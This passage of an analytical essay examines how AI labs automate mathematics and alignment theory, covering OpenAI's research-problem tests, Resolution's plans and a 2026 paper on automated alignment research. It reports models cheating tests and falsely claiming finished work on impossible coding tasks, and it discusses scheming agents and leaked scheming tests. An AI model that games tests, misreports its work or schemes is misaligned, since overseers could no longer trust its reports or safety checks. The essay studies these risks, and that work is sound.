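OpenAI did this mainly to test its models, not because the theorems might be useful. Its models scored so well on its existing mathematics tests that it needed harder ones. It built new test sets from unsolved research problems, and the October results came from that testing, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, which draws on The New York Times. A week before the release, the independent mathematicians who advise OpenAI wrote that they did not endorse testing unreleased models in this way.

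Mathematical results also help labs sell their models. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes the results as an unusual form of marketing for both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI says it used its best model on the prize problems, spending millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Labs may also have a research motive. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Quanta Magazine, for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that companies are interested in mathematics because they think general intelligence will need both the insights of machine learning and the precision of mathematics.

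This spending shows that labs can do mathematics and that their managers will pay for it, but it fits the legibility filter fairly well. An executive who can't follow the Navier–Stokes proof still knows that the problem is famous, that people had failed to solve it for decades and that a computer has checked the proof. A theorem about debate has no such reputation. Judging by DeepMind's theorems and Anthropic's interpretability work, being mathematical had seemed a bigger handicap than being slow. The October release suggests that the handicap is limited to mathematics whose value only a specialist can judge.

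The proofs are also consistent with the learned-experience explanation. OpenAI treated each one as a data point in an experiment on a model, and a researcher can trust that experiment without trusting any theory of how models behave.

The division-of-labour explanation is more vulnerable. In the invented example of comparative advantage, the lab gave up two experiments for each proof, while the university gave up only half an experiment. If the lab's unreleased model speeds up proofs more than four times as much as it speeds up experiments, the lab will give up less for each proof than the university does, and the comparative advantage in proofs will pass to the lab. That advantage would shrink if OpenAI released the model and universities could use it too. OpenAI has said it is working towards a release but has given no date.

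One way to learn more about the labs' motives is to see whether they try their models on conjectures from alignment theory. Research on heuristic arguments has been producing conjectures in complexity theory, according to Resolution's founders. A lab could add 20 conjectures from alignment theory to its next list of 4,000 problems, which would take about 0.5% of the computing. The Fields medallist on OpenAI's safety team could help choose them. OpenAI hasn't published the problems its model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell whether it has already tried any. If labs could do this and still didn't, neither the length of the work nor a shortage of chips would be a good excuse, and the more likely reason would be that they don't expect to use the answers.

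### Irving's argument for automating theory

Irving's new organisation is betting on the same development. He told 80,000 Hours that theory is potentially easier to automate than experiments, because a proof provides what machine-learning researchers call a verifiable reward. Developers can have a model attempt a proof many times, check each attempt with a program, and reward the model for those that pass. No person has to judge the attempts, and a persuasive but invalid proof gets no reward. Alignment experiments have no equivalent check, because the code may run without errors even when the researcher misinterprets the result.

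Models are weaker at tasks without a clean reward, but Irving doesn't expect them to lag by years. He believes labs already train models partly on the models' own criticism of their work, and that this method extends to vaguer tasks before it eventually breaks down. He also expects labs to buy or generate more data on such tasks as they see how customers use the models.

Resolution's founders add that proofs help people decide which lines of automated research to continue. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even an incomplete one is worth hundreds. If models produce a hundred promising ideas a day, people need a way to discard most of them. A theory that makes predictions offers two filters, because an idea has to hold up both mathematically and in experiments.

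The founders think the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that models can't yet do this as well as the best human researchers. They plan to have experienced people make many such choices and to collect data on them, so that models can gradually learn. At first they expect people and models to build up a large body of work together, as programmers already do with coding agents, rather than to leave a model alone with a list of problems. This is still a plan, and they say they are not confident automation will work in time.

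### What a proof checker accepts

Trying to write the main theorem on prover-estimator debate in Lean would probably have exposed its faulty definition of stability sooner. But automatic checking could not establish whether the arguments people care about, such as an argument that a new model is safe, are stable in the corrected sense.

The 1970 theorem about controllers defines a model too loosely, so a machine-checked proof of it would be valid but nearly useless. Mathematicians had agreed on the Navier–Stokes question long before anyone answered it. But there is no agreed statement of what it means for a superintelligent system to be aligned, so a lab can't put that question on a list of open problems.

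Suppose, with invented figures, that a theorist spends D months on definitions and on working out which theorem would matter, and P months on proofs. With a machine that proves theorems s times as fast, her project takes

D + P/s months.

If definitions and proofs each take 18 months and automation makes proofs 100 times faster, the project shrinks from 36 months to just over 18. The researcher could still have two reviews in a row with nothing to show before she had a theorem. If proofs had taken 33 of the 36 months, she would finish in under four. The gain depends on how much of the work is proof, and that share may be small in agent foundations, which is largely a search for definitions.

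The calculation slightly understates how much time automation would save, because theorists often discover that a definition is bad by trying to prove things with it. A machine that could show within a day that a definition was unproductive would also shorten D.

Models may also be starting to choose questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the problems OpenAI's model had solved were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. According to Infobae, they suspect the model posed these problems itself, and OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, part of the limit Resolution's founders describe is already weakening. But a specific and surprising question need not be important, and in alignment somebody still has to decide whether the answer is relevant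 to real systems.

### Research that people cannot reliably check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when AI agents take over that kind of judgement. Its four authors include Irving and Jacob Pfau, who also helped to found Resolution, so the paper is partly a warning about their own strategy.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents and people work out how to align the next generation of agents. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. If the probability is low enough, developers deploy the agent, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

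Some research tasks are crisp, meaning that experts can verify success, while others are fuzzy, meaning that they lack clear criteria. Proving a theorem is crisp, and so is writing the code for an experiment. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. These may include deciding what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a strong one, and deciding which research directions deserve resources. Crisp work can also involve judgements like these that are easy to miss. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to present what it found.

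Reviewers can miss errors in this work for several reasons. Training an agent on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as saving a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it. They can produce more than anyone has time to read, and their arguments may eventually use concepts that people can't understand.

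Correct papers can also together support a wrong conclusion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new agent has a 50% chance of scheming, and that ten studies all find no scheming. Each study would never find scheming in an honest agent, and would miss a schemer 30% of the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the agent is scheming falls to about 1 in 170,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that would make them miss any schemer. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 11, and another hundred studies built on the same assumption would barely change it. Studies by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions.

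In most sciences, later experiments correct such mistakes. Physicists believed in a luminiferous aether for much of the nineteenth century, and gave it up after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's paper of 1905. Developers who wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe may not have as long to correct their mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues make an argument but don't measure how errors in AI-written alignment research compare with those in human research. They accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. They do have suggestive evidence that models misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

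They recommend research on two ways of training agents for these tasks. Developers could train an agent on similar but easier tasks, if they could predict whether its skill would carry over. Or they could use scalable oversight to split a hard judgement into easier questions, though some of these would still need judgement. Existing methods also can't properly combine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

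Several of their proposed experiments would measure the problem directly. Researchers could give an agent records it has not seen from a finished project, then compare how it continues the work to what people did. They could test whether non-experts with AI help reach the same conclusions as experts. One team could also hide errors in a collection of papers for another team to find.

One of their suggestions is to use learning theory to explain how training on one task affects performance on another. So before labs can trust automated alignment research, they may need some of the theory they have neglected.

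### Problems with a score and problems without one

Automated research could bring the legibility filter back in a new form. Bowkis and colleagues mention a score called performance gap recovered, which people devised and AI agents have since tried to raise. Researchers train a strong model on answers from a weaker one, to imitate people supervising a system cleverer than they are. The score is

(trained model − weak model)/(strong model's best − weak model).

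For example, if a weak model gets 60% of questions right and a strong model could get 90% with perfect supervision, the gap is 30 percentage points. A strong model that gets 84% when trained on the weak model's answers has closed 24 of those points, so the score is 0.8. An agent can try many training methods and compare them by this score, but the score doesn't measure whether a weak model is a good stand-in for a human supervisor. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually design such scores themselves, and then a flaw in one score would spread to all the research that uses it.

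If agents let a researcher get ten scored results in the time that one used to take, and she earns the same credit for each, she gives up ten times as much credit as before when she spends an hour on a definition. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks suggests that automation would then widen the gap between the rewards for the two kinds of work, even if nobody's opinion of theory changed.

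A lab could instead have agents do most of the scored work, which would give its researchers more time for questions that have no score. That would depend on how much of the saved time they spent reading the agents' output, and the October manuscripts are not encouraging. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another mathematician couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems, according to a colleague. The difficulty in getting such papers reviewed is a shortage of people able to do it, rather than money. At the highest fee the Alignment Journal has in mind, reviewing 719 papers would cost about $1.4 million.

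Twenty-eight Fields medallists warned in September that AI labs might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding, and more than 8,000 colleagues have signed their letter. How much this matters for alignment depends on how a theorem will be used. A lab that only wanted a guarantee about a training method could use a proof nobody understood, provided people understood the statement and believed its assumptions, but theorists who are still looking for the right assumptions need to know why a proof works.

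Automation would therefore help some mathematical agendas much more than others. An AI agent could start work today on ARC's numerical target for its 432-parameter network. In the theory of debate, models could prove theorems from any given assumptions about human judgement, but people would have to say which assumptions are realistic. Agent foundations would probably gain least, because its researchers still disagree about what they should try to prove.
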